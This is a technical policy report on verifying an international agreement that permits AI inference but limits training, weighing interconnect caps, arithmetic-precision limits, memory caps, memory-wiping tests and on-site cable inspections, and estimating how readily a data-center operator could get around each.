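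Most of the protection therefore depends on the router, and Lucid Computing identifies a way around it. An operator who decides which pods sit behind which load balancer could group all the pods that hold the same stage, and then every random choice would be correct. Lucid Computing recommends that auditors reassign pods at random, and argues that even weekly reassignment would heavily burden a cheater because moving each pod's training data through the capped link takes 30 to 70 hours. By its own figures, weekly reassignment is too infrequent, because a cheater with 30 TB to move would lose about 67 of the week's 168 hours and train at the faster rate for the rest, an overall slowdown of about 40-fold. Reassignment every two or three days would leave such a cheater little or no time to train.

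Random routing also does little to hinder DiLoCo when the model fits inside one pod, because every pod needs the same averaged update and delivering it to any of them is useful. Lucid Computing's estimates don't cover training models that small.

Random routing makes the cluster less efficient. Pods may only receive requests and return answers, so when an AI agent searches the web or runs code, other machines do it and send the result back as a new request. That request will probably reach a different pod, which doesn't have the KV cache for the conversation and must process the whole conversation again. For an agent that takes 50 steps and adds 2,000 tokens at each one, the pods would process about 2.5 million tokens instead of 100,000. Lucid Computing allows for this reprocessing in its bandwidth figures but says the effect on performance needs more research. For services built around agents,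 the extra processing could easily cost more than all the network equipment.

Lucid Computing published the design before building it or having anyone attack it. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a Lucid Computing testbed of H100 servers where a government-funded team of attackers controls the test plan and publishes its results, including failures.

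### How quickly an operator could remove each limit

The times below are rough estimates for an operator who has prepared in advance.

| Limit | What the operator has to do | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Missing cables | Refit cables and transceivers | A day to several weeks |
| Slow copper | Replace the cables, and any slow ports | A day to several weeks |
| Fixed port speeds | Change a setting | Minutes |
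| Network segments | Change a setting | Minutes |
| Traffic shaper | Raise its rate, or run a cable around it | Minutes to a day |
| Two-position switch | Move the lever at every pod | Minutes to hours |
| Optical circuit switch | Send it a new arrangement | Seconds |

A cluster of 10,000 accelerators with two layers of switches has about 20,000 scale-out cables. If each cable takes five minutes to fit, 100 technicians could fit them all in about 17 hours. They would also need up to 40,000 transceivers, and a shortage of transceivers could delay the work for much longer than the labor takes. Inspectors should assume that a government planning to leave the agreement has stockpiled them.

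Optical circuit switches remove this delay. They connect one fiber to another by steering light with tiny mirrors, and software can change the connections without anyone touching a cable. Google uses them in its TPU clusters to join blocks of 64 chips into larger machines and to bypass broken blocks. An operator could keep pods disconnected during an inspection and connect them as soon as the inspector left, and the cabling would look the same. Pods that share such a switch should therefore count as connected unless each fiber between them passes through a limiter.

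Easy reversal also makes a limit easier to accept, because a government that would never accept a permanent fuse might accept a cable it can plug back in. Scher and Thiergart note that the parties could restore fast connections if large training runs became safe, and that each party could easily leave the agreement. They also see a danger in such an easy exit, and compare it to the US withdrawal from the nuclear deal with Iran after domestic priorities changed.

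Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that engineers could deploy simple software monitors and limiters in a couple of person-weeks without buying equipment, but these would give no protection against a dishonest operator. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that devices for copying traffic, which would allow closer checks, would cost less than 0.01 percent of a data center's price at its outside connections, where data rates are low, and 0.2 to 1.5 percent on the fast links inside. Slowing the links between pods should bring the cost of copying their traffic closer to the lower figure.

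If the parties remove the fast cables and leave each pod one 1 Gb/s port with a traffic shaper on it, they can adjust the pod's bandwidth cap in minutes as services change, but no shaper setting can raise it above 1 Gb/s. That rate is still enough for some low-communication training. To train at full speed again, the operator would have to refit thousands of cables in front of the inspector's cameras.

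## Limits on arithmetic precision

Instead of slowing the links between accelerators, a manufacturer could limit the precision of their arithmetic. This would make a chip poor at training, however it was connected to others, only if training needed higher precision than serving. Serving works well at very low precision, and for years training seemed to need more, but developers have since learned to train at precision almost as low as they use for serving.

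### How a chip stores numbers

Accelerators store numbers in a binary version of scientific notation. One bit holds the sign, some hold the exponent and the rest hold the fraction. The exponent bits set the range of sizes a format can cover, and the fraction bits set how closely its numbers are spaced.

| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Largest number | Gap just above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
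| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.0000001 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.008 |
| FP8 (E4M3 version) | 4 | 3 | 448 | 0.125 |
| FP4 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 0.5 |

FP4 can represent only seven magnitudes besides zero: 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. It is usable because blocks of neighboring numbers share a scaling factor. Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes two versions of this scheme. MXFP4, an open standard, uses blocks of 32 and rounds each factor to a power of two. Nvidia's own NVFP4 uses blocks of 16 and a more precise factor, and adds a second factor for the whole array.

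If the largest number in a block is 12, dividing the block by 2 reduces that number to 6, the most FP4 can hold, but a neighbor of 0.3 becomes 0.15 and rounds to zero. With one factor for the entire array, a single outlier would round small numbers to zero throughout the array. NVFP4 uses a separate factor for each block of 16 numbers, so an outlier mostly affects only the other 15 in its block.

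### Why training seemed to need more bits

Serving rounds each weight once, and the errors across thousands of weights partly cancel. Training adjusts each weight many thousands of times by tiny amounts, and rounding can erase an adjustment. For example, adding 0.001 to a weight of 1 in BF16 leaves it at 1, because 1 is the closest BF16 number to 1.001. A thousand such adjustments should double the weight but leave it unchanged. In FP32, the gaps between numbers near 1 are more than 8,000 times smaller than 0.001, so every adjustment changes the weight.

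Low precision also causes errors in long sums. Each output of a matrix multiplication is the sum of thousands of products, which the chip adds up in a register called an accumulator. Once the running total is large, small products no longer change it. *Training Deep Neural Networks with 8-bit Floating Point Numbers* (2018) found that this effect, called swamping, is particularly serious in low-precision accumulators.

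An agreement could permit only chips whose fast multipliers accept low-precision numbers. Nobody appears to have published a detailed plan for this. *Article VII*, a draft treaty clause on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would allow restrictions on numerical precision, but to separate AI from other computing rather than training from inference. Scher and Thiergart mention precision as a signal that might distinguish training from inference, and warn that many such signals look easy to fake. They estimate that purpose-built inference-only chips would take one to four years.

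### From 8 bits to 4

DeepSeek used FP8 for most of the matrix multiplications in V3, the model it trained on H800s. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it gave every 128 activations and every 128-by-128 block of weights their own scaling factor to limit the effect of outliers. It left more sensitive parts, such as attention and normalization, in BF16 or FP32, and kept a master copy of the weights in FP32 so that small corrections could accumulate. On two smaller test models, the training loss (a measure of prediction error) stayed within 0.25 percent of BF16 training. DeepSeek gave no such comparison for V3 itself. *To FP8 and Back Again* (2024) treats the need for so much custom engineering as evidence that earlier FP8 methods had not been stable enough to save money.

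Nvidia then trained a 12-billion-weight model on 10 trillion tokens in NVFP4, a 4-bit format, and compared it with a version trained in 8-bit FP8. The 4-bit model's loss was less than 1 percent higher for most of the run and slightly more than 1.5 percent higher at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, it scored 62.58 percent and the FP8 model 62.62. The 4-bit model was about three points behind on coding, which Nvidia suspects was due to noise in the tests.

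Nvidia tested the techniques by removing them one at a time partway through training, and each removal made the loss worse. One was stochastic rounding, which rounds a number up or down at random, favoring the nearer value. In FP4, a gradient entry of 1.1 becomes 1 four times out of five and 1.5 otherwise, so the average is still 1.1. Ordinary rounding would always give 1, and the error would build up in one direction. Another technique was keeping some layers in higher precision. Training failed with every linear layer (the large matrix multiplications) in FP4, so Nvidia left 16 percent of them in BF16, mostly near the end of the model. Nvidia also used a Hadamard transform, which mixes a group of numbers to spread an outlier across all of them.

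Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports 4-bit training of a much larger model, with 120 billion weights, on 25 trillion tokens. The earlier worry that low precision would lose small corrections proved partly right. By the end of training, 7 percent of the gradient's entries were exactly zero, and tests on a smaller model suggested that FP4 was rounding tiny values to zero. The finished model still did about as well on common benchmarks as others of its size.

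*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a model with 550 billion weights, 55 billion of them active for each token, which Nvidia trained on 20 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate, this took 6.6 × 10²⁴ operations, more than six times the ceiling in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. At three points in the run, Nvidia copied the model and continued training the copy in BF16. The average loss gap between the 4-bit run and these copies was below 0.4 percent. This is weaker evidence than a separate BF16 run from the start would provide, because the copies already had any harm done by the earlier 4-bit training. The run became unstable at one point, but switching to BF16 did not fix it, so low precision was probably not the cause.

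None of these runs used 4-bit numbers throughout. In the 12-billion-weight run, Nvidia kept the master weights, weight gradients and optimizer records (running averages that set the size of each update) in FP32. A chip that supports only FP4 arithmetic could not follow this recipe directly. Smaller experiments have relied less on higher precision. *Full-Stack FP4* (2026) extended FP4 to attention and the optimizer in a 3-billion-weight model and reached a final loss 0.84 percent higher than with BF16, though after only 64 billion tokens. *StoSignSGD* (2026) also stored gradients and optimizer records in FP4, but converted the records back to FP32 to calculate each update.

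The remaining FP32 work is hard to prohibit because there is so little of it. The optimizer updates each weight once per step, while the matrix multiplications use each weight for a large share of the millions of tokens in the batch. A slow general-purpose circuit could handle the updates, and inference chips usually have such circuits for normalization and similar operations.

### Building a precise product from coarse ones

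An operator can also use low-precision multipliers to calculate higher-precision products. A BF16 number has an 8-bit significand, with seven stored fraction bits and an unstored leading 1. FP8 has a 4-bit significand, so an FP8 multiplier can process half of a BF16 significand at a time.

Take the significands 181 and 203 as whole numbers. Splitting each into two 4-bit parts gives 181 = 16 × 11 + 5 and 203 = 16 × 12 + 11. The product is then

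256 × (11 × 12) + 16 × (11 × 11 + 5 × 12) + 5 × 11 = 36,743.

The chip performs four small multiplications. Multiplying by 256 or 16 only shifts the results to the left. Dropping the last product, which contributes 55, changes the answer by 0.15 percent. The error never exceeds about 1.1 percent, so three multiplications are often enough. *Performance and Numerical Aspects of Decompositional Factorizations with FP64 Floating-Point Emulation* (2025) describes the same shortcut for more precise formats. Exponents need separate treatment, usually through shared scaling factors.

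Scientists developed these methods because many simulations need FP64, which has 53 significant bits, while AI chips are fastest at low precision. *Exceeding the Numerical and Performance Characteristics of IEEE-754 SGEMM* (2026) computes FP32 products by splitting each number into three BF16 parts. *Double-Precision Matrix Multiplication Emulation via Ozaki-II Scheme with FP8 Quantization* (2026) needs 36 FP8 multiplications for each FP64 one, compared with 121 for an older method. *DGEMM with Ozaki Scheme I/II on FP4 Tensor Cores* (2026) emulates FP64 multiplication with FP4 units.

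By a rough calculation, a ban on higher-precision multipliers would do little to slow training. Nvidia says a GB200 multiplies FP4 matrices four times as fast as BF16 ones. An FP4 number has a 2-bit significand, so a BF16 product takes 16 FP4 products by the simple method and runs at a quarter of normal BF16 speed. If 16 percent of the work needs BF16, as in Nvidia's 12-billion-weight run, a chip with only FP4 multipliers would take about 2.3 times as long as an unrestricted one. If the chip also had FP8, which is twice as fast as BF16, the three-product method would reduce that factor to about 1.2. These figures leave out attention and the work of splitting the numbers, but they are far below the hundredfold slowdown that Scher and Thiergart want.

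### Restrictions that might still work

Emulation depends on accurate sums. *High-Performance and Power-Efficient Emulation of Matrix Multiplication using INT8 Matrix Engines* (2025) explains that these methods rely on accumulators that are more precise than the inputs. The product of two 4-bit parts can be as large as 225, so a row of 4,096 such products can add up to more than 900,000, which takes 20 bits to store exactly. A 14-bit accumulator can hold the exact sum of only 72 products of that maximum size.

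The H800's narrow accumulator kept only about 14 bits in FP8 multiplications, and in a test with sums of 4,096 products, errors reached nearly 2 percent. DeepSeek worked around this by moving the running total to the chip's general-purpose cores after every 128 products and adding it up there in FP32. It could overlap this with other multiplications, so the slowdown was small. A narrow accumulator would therefore block training only if the chip also had no fast way to move partial sums elsewhere.

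Limiting the precision of sums would hurt serving too, because serving performs the same multiplications as the first half of a training step and needs their sums to be at least as accurate. *A2Q+* (2024) cites a design in which 8-bit accumulators cut power use to a quarter and chip area to a fifth, so the hardware could be cheaper. But if a total overflows the accumulator, the model's accuracy can collapse, so operators would have to fit each model's weights to the chip.

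Removing stochastic rounding from chips would barely affect serving, which uses ordinary rounding, but it would also do little to prevent training. Nvidia's newest chips have circuits for it, but software can do it by adding a random amount to a number before truncating it. Training may not need it either. In *Pretraining large language models with MXFP4 on Native FP4 Hardware*, Cim, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B and found that stochastic rounding did not stabilize training once they calculated the weight gradients in FP4, while a fixed Hadamard transform did. Nvidia had found stochastic rounding essential with a different model and number format, so a rule against one technique could miss another that serves the same purpose.

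Fixing the weights in the silicon is much more restrictive. The startup Taalas sells a chip, the HC1, with Llama 3.1 8B built into its circuits. It can't run any other model, according to heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon*, and has no HBM or high-speed links, which would also make it nearly useless for training. In an article on the chip's launch, CNX Software (2026) reports that it is about ten times as fast as a chip from Cerebras, another AI hardware company, and costs a twentieth as much to build. Customers can still adjust the model with low-rank adapters, small sets of extra weights held in writable memory, so an agreement would have to limit the size of that memory.

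Large models are much harder to build into a chip. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025) estimates that hardwiring a 120-billion-weight model directly would take 176,000 square millimeters of silicon and more than 200 different sets of masks, which alone would cost about $6 billion. *TOM* (2026) notes that read-only memory is denser than the usual fast memory on a chip, needing one transistor per bit instead of six, but still cannot hold a typical language model with 16-bit weights. A 7-billion-weight model fits in 1.75 GB if every weight is −1, 0 or 1.

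Operators would also need new chips for every new model, and could correct a dangerous flaw only as far as an adapter allows. The need for new chips would matter less under an agreement that had stopped the training of better models, because existing models would go out of date more slowly. Fixed weights are therefore the most convincing restriction of this kind, but for now only for small models.

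### Testing which formats a chip supports

An inspector can test a chip's arithmetic precision by giving it calculations whose results depend on that precision. FP8 has no number between 16 and 18, so an FP8 multiplier that receives 17 × 1 returns 16, while a BF16 multiplier returns 17. To test the accumulator, the inspector can have the chip compute 128 × 128 + 1 × 1 − 128 × 128. An accumulator that keeps 14 bits loses the 1 and returns 0, while one that keeps 24 bits returns 1.

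Researchers already use such tests on Nvidia's matrix units, called tensor cores. *Hawkeye* (2026) used very small products alongside much larger ones to show that the units cut off surplus bits instead of rounding them. The details are easy to get wrong even when nobody is trying to hide them. *An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication* (2025) contradicted an earlier finding about rounding, and *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (2025) covers one behavior that was missed until a user reported a mismatch on GitHub.

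A correct answer does not prove that the chip has a precise multiplier, because software may have emulated one, so the inspector also has to time large multiplications. The inspector cannot rely on the manufacturer's list of features either. *Apple Neural Engine* (2026), a study of the AI accelerator in iPhones and Macs, counts a feature only after running it, because the engine could not execute several advertised operations. An unlisted capability is more dangerous for an agreement than a listed one that doesn't work. Apple's official software offers this engine for running finished models, but Bryngelson (2026), in *ANEForge*, ran every stage of training on it, including the weight updates.

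These tests can reveal only arithmetic that inspectors know how to request. A hidden multiplier might respond only to an unpublished instruction, or firmware might turn it off during the inspection. Some ordinary products contain undocumented units. For example, *A predictive, per-engine energy roofline of the Apple Neural Engine* (2026) lists documentation that outsiders wrote for AMX, a matrix coprocessor that Apple has never described publicly. To rule out a hidden unit, inspectors would have to take sample chips apart. They would have a fair chance of finding one, because enough extra multipliers to speed up training would take up a visible share of the die.

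## Limits on memory capacity

Training a model requires keeping several numbers in memory for each weight, while serving it requires only one. An agreement could therefore limit memory instead of links or precision, so that a pod has enough room to serve a model but not to train one of the same size.

### What training and serving keep in memory

Developers have trained many large models with the Adam optimizer, which keeps two running averages for each weight, one of recent gradients and one of their squares. In mixed-precision training, the accelerator multiplies 16-bit weights but keeps a master copy of them and both averages in FP32. *ZeRO* (Rajbhandari et al., 2019) puts the total, including a 16-bit gradient, at 16 bytes per weight.

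| Held in memory | Training, bytes per weight | Serving, bytes per weight |
|---|---|---|
| Weights used in the calculation | 2 | 0.5 to 2 |
| Gradient | 2 | none |
| Master copy of the weights | 4 | none |
| Adam's two averages | 8 | none |
| Total | 16 | 0.5 to 2 |
| Also needed | activations | KV cache |

GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 1.5 billion weights, takes up only 3 GB, but Rajbhandari and colleagues report that standard software could not train it on a 32 GB accelerator. The training state takes 24 GB, and the activations need more than the remaining 8 GB.

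A pod of 128 accelerators with 80 GB each has 10.24 TB of memory. It can hold the training state of 640 billion weights, or about 10 trillion weights for serving at one byte each. Both figures are upper limits because they leave no room for activations or cache.

Reducing the pod's memory lowers both figures together, so a cap limits the size of the model an operator can train, but it cannot rule out training altogether or limit how long it lasts. Suppose a pod has just enough memory to serve DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion weights at one byte each, plus a cache of the same size. Its 1.34 TB could still hold the training state of a model with 84 billion weights. Training that model on 2 trillion tokens, less than a seventh of what DeepSeek used for V3, would reach the 10²⁴-operation ceiling in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues.

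### Why the cap has to cover a whole pod

In ordinary data parallelism, each accelerator or group of accelerators keeps its own copy of the training state. ZeRO, a method from Rajbhandari and colleagues, removes the duplicates in three stages. It divides first the optimizer data among the accelerators, then the gradient, and finally the weights, after which each of *N* accelerators holds only 16/*N* bytes per weight. *Zero redundancy distributed learning with differential privacy* (2023) quotes results for 64 of Nvidia's older V100 accelerators. The largest model they could train had 7.6 billion weights with the first stage, 14.4 billion with the second and 128 billion with the third. At 16 bytes per weight, 128 billion weights take up 2,048 GB, which is the total memory of 64 accelerators with 32 GB each.

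A memory cap on each chip therefore does little by itself to prevent training. If the cap were 40 GB instead of 80 GB, the operator could spread the same training state over 256 accelerators, and would also gain the computing power of the added chips.

Spreading the state can require extra communication, though the first stage adds none, according to *Scaling Large Language Model Training on Frontier with Low-Bandwidth Partitioning* (2025). In the third stage, accelerators have to fetch weights from one another for the forward pass, fetch them again for the backward pass, and then combine gradients. By the cost formulas in *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026), this is about 50 percent more traffic than ordinary gradient averaging. The fast links inside a pod can carry that traffic, but a capped link between pods cannot. If two pods each held half of a 640-billion-weight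 model, each would have to fetch 640 GB per pass, which would take 59 days at 1 Mb/s.

The memory cap therefore depends on the interconnect limit. Without it, the operator can use the memory of the whole cluster.

### Serving needs memory too

The KV cache can be much larger than the model. The 72.7-billion-weight model that Lidin and colleagues trained takes 73 GB at one byte per weight. Its KV cache takes 328 KB per token, or 33 GB for a conversation of 100,000 tokens. Serving 33 such conversations at once would take about 1.16 TB including the weights, which is as much memory as the model's entire training state.

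A cap on memory per chip can hurt serving more than training. Llama 3.1 405B at one byte per weight leaves 235 GB for the key-value cache on eight 80 GB accelerators. Reducing each accelerator to 60 GB would leave only 75 GB, so cutting memory by a quarter would remove about two-thirds of the cache. An operator training a model could make up for the same cut by using a third more accelerators.

Less cache also means slower serving. *notes on software based compute usage verification*, a research note from December 2025, estimates the time for a calculation as either the arithmetic divided by the chip's peak speed or the data moved divided by its memory bandwidth, whichever is larger. The second is usually larger when generating text, because the accelerator has to read the weights again for every new token. Operators can use each read for many conversations by generating their tokens at the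 same time, but only if all the caches fit in memory.

Nvidia's H20, the inference-oriented chip it made for China, is the opposite of a memory-capped accelerator. It has more HBM than the H100 (96 GB compared with 80 GB) but much less arithmetic speed. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) cites an estimate that the H20 is one-sixth as powerful as the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. Yet IFP reports that the H20 is 20 percent faster than the H100 at inference. US rules after October 2023 restricted arithmetic performance but not memory, so Nvidia reduced the chip's arithmetic speed and kept its memory. However, the H20 is weak at training only on a per-chip basis, and a buyer can compensate by using more chips. IFP counted pending Chinese orders for 1.3 million H20s in 2025, equivalent to more than 200,000 H200s by the estimate Tang and Tran cite.

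IFP wanted the US to add memory bandwidth to its export thresholds, or to control data-center chips packaged with restricted HBM. It wanted to make the chips worse at inference, because developers now use inference to generate training data and for reinforcement learning. Under an inference-only agreement, the same restriction would impair inference, which is the permitted use.

### US controls on HBM

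In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security began controlling exports of standalone HBM. The rule restricts HBM based on its bandwidth per square millimeter, not its capacity. According to IFP, the plans had leaked nearly six months earlier, and Huawei used the time to stockpile a year's supply.

The control does not cover memory already packaged with a processor. Tom's Hardware's *AI chip smugglers exploit trade control loophole to bring banned HBM* (2026), citing The Information, describes a smuggler whose company designs cheap processors slow enough to escape the controls. The company pairs them with HBM from Samsung and SK hynix and ships the packages from South Korea to China. This is one smuggler's account, but it is consistent with the gap IFP described a year earlier.

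Two rule changes in 2026 left that gap open. In January the Bureau moved H200 exports to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review and limited shipments to half the equivalent US volume. In November it published *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which requires licenses for chips going to foreign data centers that provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold is based on arithmetic performance. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that the new data-center control excludes category 3A090.c, the entry for HBM. The US therefore restricts exports of separate HBM stacks but does not limit how much memory an otherwise permitted accelerator may carry.

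### Ways around a cap

An operator short of HBM can move most of the training state into the server's ordinary memory, a method called offloading. As *Systems for Parallel and Distributed Large-Model Deep Learning Training* (2023) describes it, the accelerator keeps the 16-bit weights and sends its gradients to the server's CPU, which stores the FP32 data, calculates the update and returns new weights. This leaves between 2 and 4 bytes per weight in HBM instead of 16. *ZeRO-Offload* (2021) claims that one accelerator can train a model ten times larger this way without losing efficiency.

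By a rough estimate, offloading would also slow training only modestly at larger scale. If 128 accelerators train a 640-billion-weight model, each handles 5 billion weights and exchanges 10 GB each way with its CPU at every step. At 32 GB/s, the PCIe speed in Sarbakysh and Moskvin's servers, that takes a third of a second in each direction. The CPUs of an eight-accelerator server also read and rewrite about 1 TB of optimizer data, which takes roughly two seconds at typical server memory speeds. Steps in Meta's largest Llama 3.1 run took 6.2 seconds, so offloading might make them around 40 percent longer, or less if the transfers and updates overlap with other work.

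A cap on HBM alone would therefore leave much of the usable memory unrestricted. Lucid Computing's example rack has 30.5 TB of memory, of which 13.5 TB is HBM. The other 17 TB could hold the FP32 data for 1.4 trillion weights. Drives could hold more, but they are slower. At the 10 GB/s that the December 2025 research note assumes, reading and rewriting each accelerator's 60 GB of optimizer data would take 12 seconds, about twice as long as Meta's whole training step.

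Activations are easier to reduce. Training normally saves them during the forward pass for use in the backward pass, but the operator can discard most of them and recalculate them when needed. Repeating the forward pass adds about two operations to the usual six per weight and token, so training takes about a third longer. The operator can also process the batch in smaller pieces and add up their gradients, with little loss of speed until the pieces are too small to use the accelerator fully.

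*Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) describes two optimizers, Adafactor and SM3, that need less memory than Adam because they keep coarser statistics. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, Adafactor can store one number for each row and column, 8,192 numbers in all, while Adam's average of squares needs almost 17 million. If Adafactor also drops the average of recent corrections, the training state falls from 16 bytes per weight to about 8. Each step is no slower, but the model may need more steps to reach the same quality.

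With offloading and recomputed activations, training could need as little as 2 bytes of HBM per weight plus working space, the same as serving in 16-bit precision. Together, these techniques would slow training less than twofold, while Scher and Thiergart want a hundredfold slowdown. A memory cap is useful only if it counts all memory in the pod, including CPU memory and drives. Even under such a cap, lighter optimizers would roughly double the size of the largest model that could be trained.

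### Counting the memory stacks

HBM is easier to inspect than most circuits because it comes in separate stacks beside the processor die. An X-ray of the package should show how many stacks there are and whether wires connect them, although nobody appears to have published a trial of this for verification. The H100's package has six positions for stacks and the 80 GB version uses five, so an inspector who counts blocks from above also has to check whether the sixth position holds working memory or filler.

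The number of memory stacks doesn't give their total capacity, because stacks differ in how many layers they have and how much each layer stores. An inspector could count the layers from a side view, but would need the memory maker's records or sample stacks to determine how much each one stores.

An HBM stack that is present but disabled is a much weaker limit than an empty position. If firmware keeps the stack off, the operator might turn it on by reinstalling an older release, and Scher and Thiergart think the H100's rollback protection is probably not secure enough to prevent this. The safest rule is to count every connected stack as usable, whatever the chip reports. An empty position is harder to fill because HBM is bonded into the package and can't be plugged in like ordinary server memory.

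### Filling memory with random data

An inspector can also test memory by having the operator fill it with random data and then return requested pieces within a short time limit. An operator that has stored something else in that space will be missing some of the data and won't have time to recreate it. Passing the test proves that the accelerator has at least a certain amount of memory and that the test data occupies it. The test cannot rule out more memory elsewhere, so the inspector still needs the X-ray.

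The test can nevertheless impose a cap on existing accelerators by keeping part of their memory full. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, stored 60 GB of random data on an H100 and sent it challenges at random times, up to two minutes apart. Each challenge required a calculation that read the data in an unpredictable order. Replies took more than 350 milliseconds longer when the data was in the server's ordinary memory instead of the accelerator's HBM. When the researchers ran a 72-billion-weight model that did not fit alongside the test data, some of the data spilled out of HBM, and the delay revealed this. The challenges had almost no effect on serving speed or power use.

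The study did not measure how often the test would flag an honest operator or miss a dishonest one, and it compared HBM only with ordinary server memory. Another accelerator could return the data over NVLink faster than server memory could, so an inspector would have to challenge the whole pod at once so that no nearby accelerator has free memory.

The December 2025 research note considers how such a test might help prove that a machine is doing only inference. According to the note, the operator could get around the test by keeping the random data on a disk or having the CPU answer the challenges. The note warns that it probably contains major errors. Its method for checking that a machine is doing useful work, not sitting idle, relies on cryptography that is far too slow for practical use. The note also suggests a simpler alternative, in which American and Chinese technicians jointly set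 up every inference server in a data center in Greenland.

### Wiping a pod

Filling all of the memory erases any training state stored there. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* lists memory wiping as an additional safeguard in a design based mainly on copying network traffic and re-running samples of the work. With a tight interconnect limit, wiping would also make it hard to train inside a single pod, because the operator would have to save its progress elsewhere before each wipe. Sending out the 16-bit weights of a 640-billion-weight model takes almost four months at 1 Mb/s. At Lucid Computing's 1 Gb/s it takes less than three hours, so regular wipes would hinder training only slightly.

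Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* reports experiments on H200 accelerators. Filling a rack's 500 TB of memory and storage with random data sent over a 400 Gb/s link would take two to three hours. Amodo Design instead sent a short random seed and had the machine generate the data from it, using a method from *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc and colleagues, 2024). Each block of data is a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, computed from earlier blocks. The inspector requests only blocks that would take a long chain of hashes to recreate.

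Amodo Design assumed a time limit of one millisecond. Its CPU could compute about 41,000 hashes in that time, so Amodo Design chose blocks that needed at least 65,536. Generating these blocks for 130 GiB of memory as a single structure would have taken 61 hours, because the method computes about 2,000 hashes for each one it keeps. Dividing the memory into smaller sections made generation much faster, and Amodo Design projects from its H200 measurements that one GB200 server tray would take 43 minutes.

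The operator has to fill all the memory in the pod at the same time, or it could move its data from one tray to the next. Amodo Design expects the wipe to miss less than 1 GiB, but it has not yet tried to erase the memory in network switches. Drives are the main obstacle because they can be slow to fill. Amodo Design's 1 TB drive was advertised at 4,000 MB/s but averaged 160 MiB/s over a full write, and at that rate filling the 15 TB of storage in a GB200 system could take more than a day. Without drives, a weekly 43-minute wipe would take less than half a percent of the pod's time, plus the time to reload the model.

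## Inspecting cables, transceivers and switches on site

To confirm a topology limit, inspectors have to visit the cluster and look at its cables. Scher and Thiergart call for regular inspections at random times. They expect the visits to be straightforward but think it will be harder to show that a pod has no secret way of communicating.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed et al., 2024) describes how inspectors check a chemical plant. They tour the site, draw up a detailed plan, examine the equipment and then review the records. A cabling inspection could follow much the same steps, except that inspectors need the operator's records first so they can compare them with what they find in the hall.

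### What the operator declares

Nuclear inspections also start from a declaration. According to Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, states report how much nuclear material they have and where it is, and inspectors check these accounts and the layout of each facility. The operator of an inference-only cluster would hand over:

- **A floor plan** with every rack, the pod it belongs to, the cable routes, and each place where a cable goes through a wall or floor.
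- **An inventory** with the serial numbers of accelerators, network cards, switches and transceivers.
- **A port map** that gives, for every port including the empty ones, the cable type, the permitted speed and the port at the other end.
- **A list of spare parts** and where the operator stores them.

The port map has to include ports not used for AI work. In servers with Nvidia's B300 accelerators, for example, the DPUs have their own connections to the repair and monitoring network, according to Nvidia's *Network Fabrics*. In Sarbakysh and Moskvin's proposed protocol, the operator attests that its monitoring covers every link between servers. An inspector can use the port map to check that claim by hand.

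A reference design from Cisco (2026) gives an idea of the scale. It connects 16 GB300 racks, with 1,152 accelerators in total, and lists the parts:

| Part | Whole design | Compute network only |
|---|---|---|
| Switches | 99 | 82 |
| Transceivers | 6,440 | 4,608 |
| Cables | 6,016 | 4,608 |

That is more than five cables per accelerator, not counting the NVLink connections and small management switches inside each rack. The compute network is two separate networks, or planes, and every accelerator has a 400 Gb/s link to each. An inspector who checked only one plane would miss half the bandwidth.

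Inspectors need a cluster's plans to know how many switches to expect, because the ratio of switches to accelerators varies between designs. AMD estimates about 61 switches for a cluster of roughly 2,000 of its accelerators, while a design in Nvidia's guide to GB200 networks uses 1,040 switches for 9,216 accelerators.

At two minutes per cable, checking all 6,016 cables in Cisco's design would take 200 hours, or a working week for five teams. A cluster under an interconnect limit is much quicker to check. If each rack is a pod, the operator removes the 144 compute cables that lead out of it, and the inspector mostly has to confirm that sockets are empty. Each rack has 112 fast sockets: 72 for the compute network, 36 on the DPUs and 4 on the management switches. At ten seconds per socket, one person could check all 16 racks in about five hours.

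### Walking the hall

AMD's *Data Center Design Guide* describes two kinds of hall. In older ones, cables often run under a raised floor, where an inspector would have to lift panels to see them. Racks of AI accelerators are usually too heavy for raised floors, so newer halls have concrete floors and carry cables in overhead trays. Overhead cables are easier to follow, at least until they leave the room, so inspectors also need access to adjoining rooms. Nuclear inspections provide a precedent, since under some agreements they also cover neighboring buildings that contain no nuclear material.

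At each rack, the inspectors compare serial numbers with the inventory and pull out a few server trays. A GB300 tray has four main network adapters and one DPU, so any additional network card needs an explanation.

Inspectors can tell a fiber cable from a copper one by its plug, but the plug doesn't show how fast a copper link is. Cisco's design uses one type of copper cable for 1 Gb/s connections and another for 10 Gb/s, and both have the same plug. A port that meets Lucid Computing's cap of 1 Gb/s can therefore look the same as one that runs at 10 Gb/s.

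| Item | What the inspector can read | What the operator can change | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cable | Type, printed rating, end labels | Labels easily, printing with more effort | Trace it or unplug one end |
| Transceiver | Maker, serial number, rated speed | All of these | Count the lit strands |
| Switch | Model, serial number, sockets | Nameplate and reported name | Count the sockets, open the case |
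| Neighbor record | Device and port at the other end | Names, and whether a port reports at all | Unplug the cable |

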